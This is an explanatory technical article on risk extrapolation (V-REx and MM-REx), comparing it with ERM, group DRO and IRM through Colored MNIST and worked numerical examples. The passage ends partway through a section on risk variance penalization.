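# Risk extrapolation (V-REx and MM-REx): penalizing differences in loss across training environments

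## Background: environments, risks and features that stop working

Risk extrapolation (REx) is a method for training one machine learning model on data from several sources so that it keeps working when conditions change. Ordinary training makes the average loss small. REx also pushes the model's average losses in the separate sources towards equality, because a feature that helps more in one source than in another may stop helping somewhere else. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) introduced two forms of REx in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. MM-REx minimizes a worst-case weighted sum of the losses, and V-REx adds a penalty on their variance.

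The usual example of the problem comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which describes a hypothetical neural network trained to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand in green pastures, and most camels stand in deserts. The network fits these photographs well but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned, roughly, to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The landscape is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes from place to place.

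That case is a thought experiment, but real datasets have the same problem. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Negation words like "never" happen to be more common in the contradictory pairs because of how crowd workers wrote the sentences. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a model can rely on these words and do well on average while failing on contradictory pairs without negation.

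### Environments and risk

When photographs from different sources are pooled, nothing marks the grass as a less reliable feature than the cow, since both predict the label. Recording where each photograph came from can help. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and pasture is strong in both countries, but the difference suggests that it could vary more. Arjovsky and colleagues criticize common practice for discarding this information. For example, the handwriting in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, shuffled it so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers.

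An *environment* (many papers say *domain*) is one separately labelled source of data, with its own distribution $P_e(x,y)$ of inputs $x$ and labels $y$. The task stays the same across environments, and so does the loss function $\ell$, which scores a prediction against the true label. A model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ then has one *risk* per environment, its expected loss there:

$$R_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y).$$

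In practice one estimates it by the average loss on a sample from that environment.

Textbook theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. In *out-of-distribution generalization*, the test environment differs from every training environment, and the learner gets no data from the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues write the goal as minimizing $\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_e$, where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes unobserved environments. No one can compute that maximum, so any method needs an assumption linking seen environments to unseen ones. Krueger and colleagues assume that the training environments differ from each other in roughly the same ways that the test environment will differ from them, though perhaps much more mildly.

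Much of the argument for REx rests on one piece of algebra: for a fixed model and a fixed loss, risk is linear in the distribution. Suppose someone builds a mixed dataset by picking environment $e$ with probability $q_e$ and then drawing an example from it. The mixed distribution is $Q = \sum_e q_e P_e$, and the risk on it is

$$R_Q(\theta) = \int \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\sum_e q_e P_e(x,y)\,dx\,dy = \sum_e q_e R_e(\theta).$$

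So a model with risks of 0.1 and 0.3 in two environments has a risk of 0.2 on an even blend, and 0.25 if three quarters of the examples come from the harder environment. This calculation applies only to a fixed model. Combining the best models for each environment generally doesn't produce the best model for the blend, and the formula can't be used to predict the result of training on the blend.

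### Two ways for a distribution to change

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, and either can differ between environments. *Covariate shift* is a change in $P(x)$, the mix of inputs, with $P(y \mid x)$ unchanged. The other possibility is that the label's dependence on the input changes. Krueger and colleagues separate the two with a toy problem that has three possible inputs and two possible labels. Here it is with illustrative numbers, each cell giving the share of all examples in that environment:

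| | x=0, y=0 | x=0, y=1 | x=1, y=0 | x=1, y=1 | x=2, y=0 | x=2, y=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Environment 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Environment 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Environments 1 and 3 differ only by covariate shift. Input 0 is twice as common in environment 3 and input 1 is half as common, but three quarters of the examples with input 1 have label 0 in both environments. Each input is as common in environment 2 as in environment 1, but the label proportions for input 2 change. Half of the examples with input 2 have label 1 in one environment, and three quarters do in the other.

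*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) warns that the prediction rule may need to change under covariate shift, even though the right answer for each input stays the same. Learning from finite data can favour simple functions that fit well where the training inputs are common but may fit badly where the test inputs are common. If the test inputs lie entirely outside the range of the training inputs, there is no reason to expect success without some prior knowledge.

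Which kind of change to expect depends partly on the direction of causation. If the input causes the label, Schölkopf and colleagues argue, a new mix of inputs gives no reason to think that the mechanism has changed too, so $P(y \mid x)$ should hold. If the label causes the input, $P(y \mid x)$ changes whenever the frequency of the labels does. They put handwritten digits in this second class, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Arjovsky and colleagues present the opposite view in a dialogue between two fictional students. One student holds that image labels are human annotations, so the pixels cause the label and $P(y \mid x)$ is close to fixed. The other concludes that ordinary training is then very likely to succeed, but names an exception, an X-ray image whose label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient. The more image problems have a stable $P(y \mid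 x)$, the less need there is for a special method like REx.

### ERM, group DRO and IRM

*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is ordinary training. It pools all $n$ training examples, ignores which environment each came from, and minimizes the average loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

With environments of equal size this is the plain average of their estimated risks.

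*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) minimizes the highest risk among the training environments:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{e}\ R_e(\theta).$$

Sagawa and colleagues start from the broader aim of minimizing the risk on the worst mixture of the groups in the training data. This aim reduces to the formula above because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so a single group always attains the worst case.

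The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Most backgrounds match the bird's habitat, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard ERM network reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in its worst group. Each group is a combination of background and label, so defining the groups requires knowing in advance that the background is the spurious feature. Defining environments requires knowing only that the data sources differ, but the rare mismatched cases remain a minority scattered within each source.

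*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) splits the model into a feature extractor $\Phi$ and a final classifier $w$, and seeks features for which the same $w$ is the best choice in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every training environment } e.$$

That is one optimization nested in another, and it is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes $w$ at the number 1 and penalizes the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to $w$. This gradient is zero when no small rescaling of the output would improve the predictions.

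Their first example shows what the constraint is after. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, which in turn causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

The training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. A least-squares regression of $Y$ on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of exactly 1 in both. $X_2$ is a much better predictor in training because it is $Y$ plus a little noise. But if something else set $X_2$ to a million in a new environment, any rule that uses $X_2$ would predict badly. The rule $\hat Y = X_1$ would still work. It is the *causal predictor*, which uses only the direct causes of the label, in the way they produce it. ERM and group DRO don't find this rule here because both put a large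 weight on $X_2$.

### Colored MNIST

The standard test problem in this literature is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the grayscale digits of MNIST. The recipe has four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
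3. Choose a colour that agrees with the final label with a set probability: 80% in one training environment, 90% in the other, 10% in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red or green accordingly.

Red goes with label 1 in the original task. Krueger and colleagues use green for label 1 instead, but the swap doesn't affect the task. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports 25,000 images in each training environment and 10,000 in the test environment.

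The problem is hard because the colour is assigned after the labels are flipped. It depends on the final label, so it carries information about the flips that the digit's shape does not. A model that recognises every digit can recover the preliminary label, but the final label differs from it in a random 25% of cases. A model that uses shape alone can therefore be at most 75% accurate in all three environments.

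| Rule | Accuracy, 80% environment | Accuracy, 90% environment | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Go by shape (perfect reader) | 75% | 75% | 75% |

ERM relies on colour because colour predicts the label better than shape does in the pooled training data. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of images and shape in 75%. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.25 × 0.85, or about 21%, of all images, while shape is right and colour wrong in 0.75 × 0.15, or about 11%. So when the two point to different classes, colour is right nearly two times in three.

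Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, worked this out exactly by reducing each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, with labels of +1 and −1. The ERM solution under squared loss outputs 0.89 when both bits are +1, and −0.31 when shape is +1 and colour is −1. The colour alone decides the sign of the prediction, while the shape affects how confident it is. In the test environment, the prediction is wrong 90% of the time and the loss (half the squared error) is 0.985. The best shape-only predictor has a loss of 0.375. A predictor that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5, lower than ERM's because it is never confidently wrong. The real network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM got 17.1% of the test labels right, compared with 10% in the two-bit version.

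Group DRO minimizes the worst case over the two training environments, so it still selects the colour rule. That rule's highest training error is 20%, in the 80% environment, while the shape rule errs on 25% of images in every environment.

The environments differ only in how often the colour disagrees with the label, which is 20% and 10% of the time in the two training environments and 90% at test. A mixture's disagreement rate is the weighted average of the training rates, so mixing can only produce rates from 10% to 20%. Reaching 90% takes a weight of 8 on the 20% environment and −7 on the 10% environment. These weights add up to 1, and 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. We cannot draw a sample with negative probability, but we can compute the same weighted sum of the risks. MM-REx extends group DRO by allowing some negative weights.

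Colour can be spuriously correlated with the label even when $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same across environments. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a variant in which each digit gets a random colour and a selection step then keeps some combinations of digit and colour more often than others. The share of label-1 images with the associated colour is again 90% and 80% in training and 10% at test. But the digit determines the label, so the colour adds no information once the digit is known. This is pure covariate shift, and ERM does not need the colour if it has enough data and a flexible enough model.

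### From invariant causal prediction to REx

REx came out of a short line of work on invariance. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015; journal version 2016), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen started from the fact that a variable's distribution, given all its direct causes, stays the same when an experimenter intervenes on anything other than the variable itself. Their method, invariant causal prediction, looks for sets of variables that predict a target by regression with the same error distribution in every environment, and keeps the variables that all such sets share. It suits data in which each variable has a meaning of its own, such as the gene activities in the knockout experiments they analysed.

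The method does not suit images, because no single pixel causes a label. Arjovsky and colleagues add that it covers only linear models and that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. In July 2019, they introduced IRM to try to extend the idea to features that a network learns.

The first REx preprint followed in March 2020. It kept the aim but changed what has to match across environments to the average size of the errors, which is a weaker requirement than matching their whole distribution. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2021. They prove that variants of REx can recover the causal mechanism behind the label. They emphasize problems that combine covariate shift with shifts like those in Colored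 MNIST, and report better results than IRM on these problems.

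## The authors' case: preparing for larger versions of the shifts already seen

No model can do well in every environment, so anyone who wants out-of-distribution generalization has to decide which test distributions to prepare for. In robust optimization, these distributions make up the *perturbation set*, and training minimizes the highest risk within it. When all the data come from one source, researchers usually choose this set by assumption. For example, they might hold $P(y \mid x)$ fixed and let the input distribution move a limited distance from the training distribution. Krueger and colleagues instead base the set on the differences between training environments. They expect a test environment to differ in the same ways, but allow for much larger differences than the training data contain.

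Group DRO also relies on the training environments, but covers only mixtures of them. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) recounts that, for squared error, Group DRO's guarantee extends to the *convex hull* of the training distributions, which contains every weighted sum of them whose weights add up to 1 and are never negative. The Colored MNIST test environment lies outside the hull because it takes weights of 8 and −7 on the training environments. REx is designed for sums like this, called *affine combinations*, whose weights still add up to 1 but may be negative.

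Krueger and colleagues also give a geometric reason for looking beyond the convex hull of the training environments. In a space with many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so a new random point almost always falls outside the hull of a modest sample. Environments can differ in many attributes, so a new one will probably fall outside the hull of the old ones too. This is a good argument against considering only mixtures of the training environments, but a similar problem applies to REx. The affine combinations of three environments form a plane, and a random point in a high-dimensional space will fall outside that plane too. REx therefore depends on test environments lying roughly along the directions in which the training environments differ.

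### Flattening the risk

For a fixed model, risk is linear in the distribution, so the training risks determine the risk on every affine combination of the training environments. With two environments the risks lie on a line, and with three they lie on what the authors call the risk plane. If every training risk equals $r$, the plane is flat, because

$$\sum_e \lambda_e r = r \sum_e \lambda_e = r$$

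for any weights $\lambda_e$ that add up to 1, however extreme they are. If the risks differ, extrapolation magnifies the difference.

Colored MNIST shows by how much. Write $R_{80}$ and $R_{90}$ for a model's risks in the two training environments and $R_{10}$ for its risk in the test environment, after the percentage of images whose colour agrees with the label. The weights of 8 and −7 give

$$R_{10} = 8R_{80} - 7R_{90} = R_{80} + 7\,(R_{80} - R_{90}).$$

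A gap between the training risks adds seven times its size to the test risk. The colour rule has training error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, so the gap of 0.1 adds 0.7, for a test error rate of 0.9. The shape rule has no gap, so its error rate stays at 0.25.

Krueger and colleagues checked this on real networks, which they trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) with different penalties on unequal risk. A straight line through the two training risks accurately predicted the risks in other environments. Most of that accuracy follows from algebra, because the risk is a weighted average of the loss on images whose colour agrees with the label and the loss on images whose colour doesn't. The prediction could still have failed if the networks had memorized the training images, because their training risks would then have been too low to predict the risks on new images. The more informative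 result is that stronger penalties made the line flatter, as the networks came to rely on shape instead of colour. Networks with flatter lines did worse in environments close to the training pair and better where the colour correlation was reversed. The authors also point out that group DRO would have led to a fairly weak penalty, the one with the lowest worst-case training risk.

The main counterintuitive claim in the case for REx is that a model may have to get worse on its training data to do well elsewhere. REx aims both to lower the training risks and to make them more similar. These aims conflict whenever the lowest risk could fall further, because that would widen the gap between it and the others. Fairness researchers had already proposed equal risk across groups, such as men and women, as a goal in itself, but Krueger and colleagues seek equal risk across training environments as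 a means of generalizing to new ones.

Extrapolation also amplifies sampling error. If the two training risks are independent estimates with the same standard error, weights of 8 and −7 multiply that error by $\sqrt{64+49}$, or about 10.6. A small gap between the risks might come from a spurious feature or from sampling error, and finite data can't distinguish the two. The authors therefore advise against requiring exactly equal risks in practice. They treat how strongly to enforce equality as a setting to tune, which in effect determines how large a perturbation set the model is trained to handle.

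### MM-REx

Minimax REx puts this directly into the objective. With $m$ training environments, it minimizes

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(\theta) = \max_{\lambda}\ \bigl(\lambda_1 R_1(\theta) + \cdots + \lambda_m R_m(\theta)\bigr).$$

The maximum is over weights that sum to 1 and are each at least a chosen limit, $\lambda_{\min}$. At $\lambda_{\min}=0$, the weighted sums are ordinary mixtures and the method is group DRO. At $\lambda_{\min}=1/m$, all weights must be equal, so the objective is the average risk, which is ERM when the environments are the same size. A negative $\lambda_{\min}$ allows weighted sums outside the convex hull.

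The maximum looks hard to compute but has a simple form. Let environment 1 have the highest risk, and write the others as $R_e = R_1 - d_e$, where $d_e \ge 0$ is the distance below the highest. Since the weights add up to 1,

$$\sum_e \lambda_e R_e = R_1 - \sum_{e \ge 2} \lambda_e d_e.$$

To make this as large as possible, give every environment except the worst the lowest weight allowed, $\lambda_{\min}$. The worst one must then receive $1-(m-1)\lambda_{\min}$ for the total to be 1. Substituting these weights gives

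$$R_{\text{MM-REx}} = (1 - m\lambda_{\min})\,\max_e R_e + \lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^m R_e .$$

An equivalent way to write it, with $\bar R$ for the average risk, is

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}} = \bar R + (1-m\lambda_{\min})\,(\max_e R_e - \bar R).$$

So MM-REx is average risk plus a penalty on the distance between the worst environment and the average. Group DRO has the same penalty with a strength of 1, and a negative $\lambda_{\min}$ makes it stronger. (The 2020 preprint by Krueger and colleagues writes $-\beta$ for $\lambda_{\min}$, which is easy to confuse with the $\beta$ in V-REx.)

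As $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, the MM-REx objective grows without limit for any model with unequal training risks, because it is at least $\max_e R_e - \lambda_{\min}\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest gap between two training risks. The objective stays finite only for models with equal risks, and among these MM-REx selects the one with the lowest risk.

The perturbation set is an enlarged convex hull whose corners are $m$ extrapolated environments. With two training environments and $\lambda_{\min}=-7$, each corner gives one environment a weight of 8 and the other a weight of −7, and one of the corners is the Colored MNIST test environment. MM-REx needs less extrapolation than this to reject colour. With error rates as the risks, the colour rule has a worst-case risk of $0.2 - 0.1\lambda_{\min}$ and the shape rule has 0.25, so the shape rule is better once $\lambda_{\min}$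 falls below −0.5. At −0.5, colour disagrees with the label 25% of the time in the worst corner, as often as shape does.

### V-REx

Variance REx replaces the worst case with a penalty on the spread of all the risks:

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(\theta) = \sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1(\theta),\ldots,R_m(\theta)), \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

The variance is the average squared distance of the risks from their mean, $\frac1m\sum_e (R_e-\bar R)^2$. At $\beta = 0$ the penalty disappears and V-REx is ERM, again for environments of equal size. As $\beta \to \infty$, the objective becomes infinite for every model with unequal risks, so V-REx has the same limit as MM-REx.

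A useless model can easily have equal risk in every environment. A binary classifier that gives both labels a probability of 50% on every input has a log loss of about 0.69 in all of them. The penalty is zero both for this classifier and for a Colored MNIST classifier that reads digits perfectly, so only the sum of the risks distinguishes them. Krueger and colleagues therefore define their principle as choosing the lowest-risk predictor among those with equal risks.

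The variance is also half the average squared difference between pairs of environments:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^m (R_i - R_j)^2 .$$

If you average the squared difference in risk over all pairs of environments and expand the square, you get a multiple of the mean of the squared risks minus the square of the mean risk, which is the variance. V-REx therefore penalizes every pair of environments with different risks, whereas MM-REx compares the worst risk with the average risk.

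With two environments, the methods differ only in how they measure the gap between the two risks. MM-REx becomes the average risk plus $\frac{1-2\lambda_{\min}}{2}|R_1-R_2|$, while V-REx penalizes $\frac14(R_1-R_2)^2$. With more than two, MM-REx gives the same weight to every environment below the worst, so it isn't a penalty on pairwise absolute differences. *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) connects the two objectives more generally through a penalty on the standard deviation.

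A value of $\beta$ means little without the formula that goes with it. Krueger and colleagues add the variance to the sum of the risks, but others add it to their mean. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, use V-REx in a search for directions in a language model's internal activations that encode concepts such as toxicity, and they add the variance to an average of losses over environments. The two conventions are easy to convert:

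$$\sum_e R_e + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R) = m\left(\bar R + \frac{\beta}{m}\,\mathrm{Var}(R)\right).$$

The same coefficient therefore makes the penalty $m$ times stronger in the version based on the mean. In the toxicity experiment, the environments are eight target groups, such as women and people with physical disabilities, so the factor would be eight. Some formulas also define the variance as a sum of squared distances without dividing by $m$, as Krueger and colleagues do in one of their proofs.

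The relative strength of the V-REx penalty also depends on the scale of the loss. Doubling the loss doubles the sum of the risks but quadruples their variance, so the penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the sum. This helps explain why useful values of $\beta$ span such a wide range. The authors searched between 100 and 1,000,000 on a version of Colored MNIST, and between 0.0001 and 10 on VLCS, a set of photographs from four sources. MM-REx isn't sensitive to scale in this way, because doubling every risk just doubles its objective.

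### An example with three risks

If a model has risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in three environments and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, MM-REx gives the first two environments weights of −1 and the third a weight of 3. The weighted sum is −0.2 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.0. The closed form gives the same value, 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.0 = 1.0.

For V-REx, the risks sum to 1.0 and their variance is about 0.0156. With $\beta = 10$ the objective is 1.0 + 0.156 = 1.156. To see what gradient descent would do next, differentiate the objective with respect to each risk:

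$$\frac{\partial R_{\text{V-REx}}}{\partial R_e} = 1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}(R_e - \bar R).$$

This is the weight the environment receives in the next training step. At $\beta=10$ the weights are about 0.11, 0.78 and 2.11. They add up to 3, as they do under ERM with a sum of risks, but V-REx has moved most of the easiest environment's weight to the hardest one. The weight on the easiest environment is $1 - 0.0889\beta$, which reaches zero at $\beta = 11.25$. Above that value the weight is negative, and training raises the lowest risk.

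A second model with a risk of 0.55 in all three environments would be worse than the first model in each of them, including the hardest.

| Objective | Weights on the risks 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | Uneven model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (average risk) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.333 | 0.55 |
| Group DRO | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| MM-REx, λ_min = −1 | −1, −1, 3 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| V-REx, β = 10 | 0.11, 0.78, 2.11 | 1.156 | 1.65 |
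| V-REx, β = 20 | −0.78, 0.56, 3.22 | 1.311 | 1.65 |
| V-REx, β = 50 | −3.44, −0.11, 6.56 | 1.778 | 1.65 |

Lower values are better within each row. The uneven model scores better under ERM and group DRO. The flat model scores better under MM-REx, and would for any $\lambda_{\min}$ below −0.1. Under V-REx, the flat model scores better only when $0.0156\beta$ exceeds 0.65, the difference between the two sums. This requires a $\beta$ above about 42, or about 14 in the version based on the mean.

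The flat model is worse in all three training environments, but there is good reason to choose it if the test environment is a larger version of the differences among them. With weights of −1, −1 and 3 on the training environments, the uneven model has a risk of 1.0, while the flat model still has 0.55. If the test environment is a mixture of the training environments, the uneven model is always better.

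Both objectives can also improve when the model gets worse in one environment without getting better in any other. Suppose the first model's lowest risk rises from 0.2 to 0.25 and nothing else changes. MM-REx falls from 1.0 to 0.95, and V-REx with $\beta=20$ falls from 1.311 to 1.283. The authors hope that a low risk in one environment comes from a feature that is unusually helpful there, so that raising the risk means giving up the feature. But the objectives depend only on the risks, so they improve in the same way if the model makes random mistakes in its best environment.

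### Negative probabilities

The probabilities in an affine combination of distributions always add up to 1, but some may be negative. In environment 1 of the toy problem with three inputs and two labels, input 2 has label 0 in 20% of all examples and label 1 in another 20%. In environment 2, the shares are 10% and 30%. Weights of 2 on environment 2 and −1 on environment 1 give shares of 0% and 40%, which is a possible environment where input 2 always has label 1. Weights of 3 and −2 give −10% and 50%, which no dataset can have.

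Krueger and colleagues interpret a negative probability as a positive probability with the sign of the loss reversed, which leaves the total unchanged. In the example, the objective would improve whenever the model did worse on input 2 with label 0. Log loss has no upper limit, so a model trained on this one combination could drive the objective to minus infinity by assigning label 1 a probability closer and closer to 1.

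MM-REx prevents this because it uses the worst combination of weights. The reverse weights, 3 on environment 1 and −2 on environment 2, give label 0 a 40% share and label 1 none, so a model that is certain of label 1 has a very large loss under them. More generally, equal weights of $1/m$ are always allowed, so the MM-REx objective can never fall below the average risk. For V-REx, the variance grows with the square of the gap between risks, while the gain from lowering the sum grows only linearly.

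Penalizing differences in risk makes the model cautious about features that vary. Between environments 1 and 2, 10% of all examples move from label 0 to label 1. The risk changes by 0.1 times the difference between the losses on the two labels. This change is zero only if the model gives both labels equal probability, so making the risks fully equal requires a prediction of 50% for input 2. ERM trained on all three environments would predict label 1 with a probability of about 58%, its frequency in the pooled data.

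The enlarged hull can quickly extend beyond the possible distributions. Krueger and colleagues give an example with two independent yes-or-no features. The first is present 40% or 60% of the time and the second 10% or 90% of the time, and the four training environments cover every pairing of these frequencies. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1/2$, the worst environment gets a weight of 2.5. At one corner of the hull, the first feature then has a frequency of 80%, which is reasonable, but the second has a frequency of 170%, which is impossible. The hull grows in proportion to the variation already seen, so it reaches impossible distributions soonest in the directions that the training data cover best.

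Negative weights also complicate the theory, because a combination of risks with negative weights may not be convex in the model's parameters even if the risk in each environment is. Sagawa and colleagues' result on how fast group DRO converges extends to negative weights only when the combination is convex. Krueger and colleagues leave open when the combination is convex and how negative weights affect the solution that training finds.

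### Costly and cheap inputs

REx is also meant to help under covariate shift. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with inputs of two types, costly and cheap. The model has to name the type but is so limited that it can only guess, answering "cheap" with the same probability $p$ every time. Correct answers cost nothing. Calling a cheap input costly has a loss of 2, and calling a costly input cheap has a loss of 4. If a share $q$ of the inputs is costly, the risk is

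$$R_q(p) = 2(1-p)(1-q) + 4pq .$$

(The paper describes $p$ as the probability of answering "costly", but its formula fits only the opposite reading.)

Suppose that 10% of the inputs are costly in one training environment and 20% in the other. ERM always answers "cheap", which has the lowest average risk because costly inputs are rare. Group DRO does the same, because this policy also has the lowest risk in the harder environment. At $p = 1/3$, the risk is $\frac43(1-q)+\frac43 q = \frac43$ for every $q$. This is the only policy with equal risks in both environments.

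| Policy | 10% costly | 20% costly | One third costly | All costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "cheap" | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| "Cheap" one time in three | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The equal-risk policy minimizes the worst case over every possible share of costly inputs. Group DRO would find it only if that share were below one third in one training environment and above one third in another. REx can find it from any two environments with different shares, which is the authors' point. But this protection more than triples the risk in one training environment, and it lowers the test risk only if costly inputs make up more than a third of the test data.

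MM-REx switches to $p = 1/3$ once $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below −4/3, because at that point the hardest extrapolated environment has one third costly inputs. V-REx stays with "always cheap" up to a $\beta$ of about 18, then gradually lowers $p$, which is roughly $1/3 + 12.2/\beta$. At $\beta=100$ it still answers "cheap" 46% of the time.

The example depends on the model being unable to tell the inputs apart. If it could, it would have no loss in any environment and nothing to trade off. Krueger and colleagues expect covariate shift to be a problem mainly when capacity or data is limited. They argue that REx can then shift emphasis towards inputs that are rare in training, which invariance alone gives no reason to do.

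### Why the authors use V-REx in most experiments

Krueger and colleagues use MM-REx mainly to explain the idea and V-REx to train networks. The MM-REx gradient changes abruptly when a different environment becomes the one with the highest risk. With two environments, $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ and risks of 0.30 and 0.31, MM-REx gives the risks weights of −1 and 2. If one training step reverses their order, the weights become 2 and −1, even though the risks have barely changed. With $\beta=10$, V-REx gives the original risks weights of 0.95 and 1.05, and both weights approach 1 as the risks become equal.

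In practice, MM-REx training tended to reach a stage where the risks were close together and the environment with the highest risk changed from one iteration to the next. The average risk then fell only slowly. The jump in the gradient does have one benefit. In the costly and cheap example, it lets MM-REx make the risks exactly equal with a finite setting, while V-REx only brings them closer to equality as $\beta$ grows.

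On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7% (± 0.9) and MM-REx reached 66.1% (± 1.5). MM-REx's results also varied more between runs on versions of the task with added covariate shift. The authors think V-REx's smoother gradient may explain these differences, but they didn't isolate its effect, and they chose settings with access to the test data. They mention that the training algorithm Sagawa and colleagues designed for group DRO might also make MM-REx easier to optimize.

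### Underfitting and noise

A high risk can mean that the model has neglected an environment, or that the labels there are hard for any model to predict. Krueger and colleagues concede that REx does not distinguish between the two. In the three-risk example, suppose the model has a risk of 0.5 in the hardest environment because it has learned too little about the inputs common there. The extra weight can then help lower the risk. But if the 0.5 consists entirely of random label noise, no amount of weight will lower it, and the only way to equalize the risks is to make the model worse in the other two environments.

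Pure covariate shift can cause this even when the labels follow the same rule everywhere. In environments 1 and 3 of the toy problem, half of the examples with input 0 and a quarter of those with input 1 have label 1. The best possible log loss is about 0.69 on input 0 and 0.56 on input 1. Input 1 is twice as common as input 0 in environment 1 and half as common in environment 3, so a perfect predictor has a higher risk in environment 3. Making the risks exactly equal would require raising the loss on input 1 to 0.69, for example by predicting 50% there too, and the model would lose a relationship that is the same in both environments.

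The authors expect IRM to do better than REx when some environments are intrinsically harder, because IRM compares which classifier is best in each environment, not how low the risk gets. In the preprint they called comparing risks fairly across different noise levels "a key unresolved challenge for REx". When they prove that equal risk can lead to the causal predictor, they avoid this problem by assuming that the data are *homoskedastic*, meaning that the irreducible error is the same for every input.

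## The statistical reading: a bound over environments drawn at random

Krueger and colleagues defend their penalties as preparation for larger versions of the differences already seen. A statistical defence is also possible if the training environments are treated as a random sample from a population. For example, if a model's risk varies a lot among a few randomly chosen hospitals, it is probably high in some of the hospitals not sampled, and the spread of the observed risks helps to estimate how high. The penalty then adds a safety margin to the average risk.

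Xie, Ye and colleagues develop this idea in *Risk Variance Penalization* (RVP). They replace the variance in V-REx with its square root, the standard deviation:

$$R_{\text{RVP}}(\theta) = \bar R + c\,\mathrm{SD}(R_1,\ldots,R_m).$$

Risks and their standard deviation have the same units, so the coefficient $c$, unlike $\beta$, keeps its meaning when the scale of the loss changes.

### The worst case within a ball of weights

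RVP has the same kind of worst-case interpretation as MM-REx, but with a differently shaped set of weights. Take all weights $\lambda_e$ that add up to 1 and lie within a distance $\rho$ of the equal weights $1/m$. The differences $\lambda_e - 1/m$ add up to zero, so subtracting the average risk from every $R_e$ changes nothing in their weighted sum:

$$\sum_e \lambda_e R_e = \bar R + \sum_e \left(\lambda_e - \tfrac1m\right)(R_e - \bar R).$$

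By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most the length of the first list of differences times the length of the second. The first length is at most $\rho$ and the second is $\sqrt m\,\mathrm{SD}(R)$. Therefore

$$\sum_e \lambda_e R_e \le \bar R + \rho\sqrt m\,\mathrm{SD}(R),$$

which is RVP with $c = \rho\sqrt m$. The two sides are equal when the weights rise in proportion to the risks:

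$$\lambda_e = \frac1m\left(1 + c\,\frac{R_e-\bar R}{\mathrm{SD}(R)}\right).$$

For a large $c$, this formula gives negative weights to the environments with the lowest risks. If the weights also have a lower limit $\lambda_{\min}$, the bound is exact only when that limit is low enough to allow these negative weights.

The model with risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 shows how closely this matches MM-REx.

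| Set of weights | Worst weights in the set | Worst weighted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ball whose worst weights respect the limit of −1 (c ≈ 3.74) | −1, 0, 2 | 0.8 |
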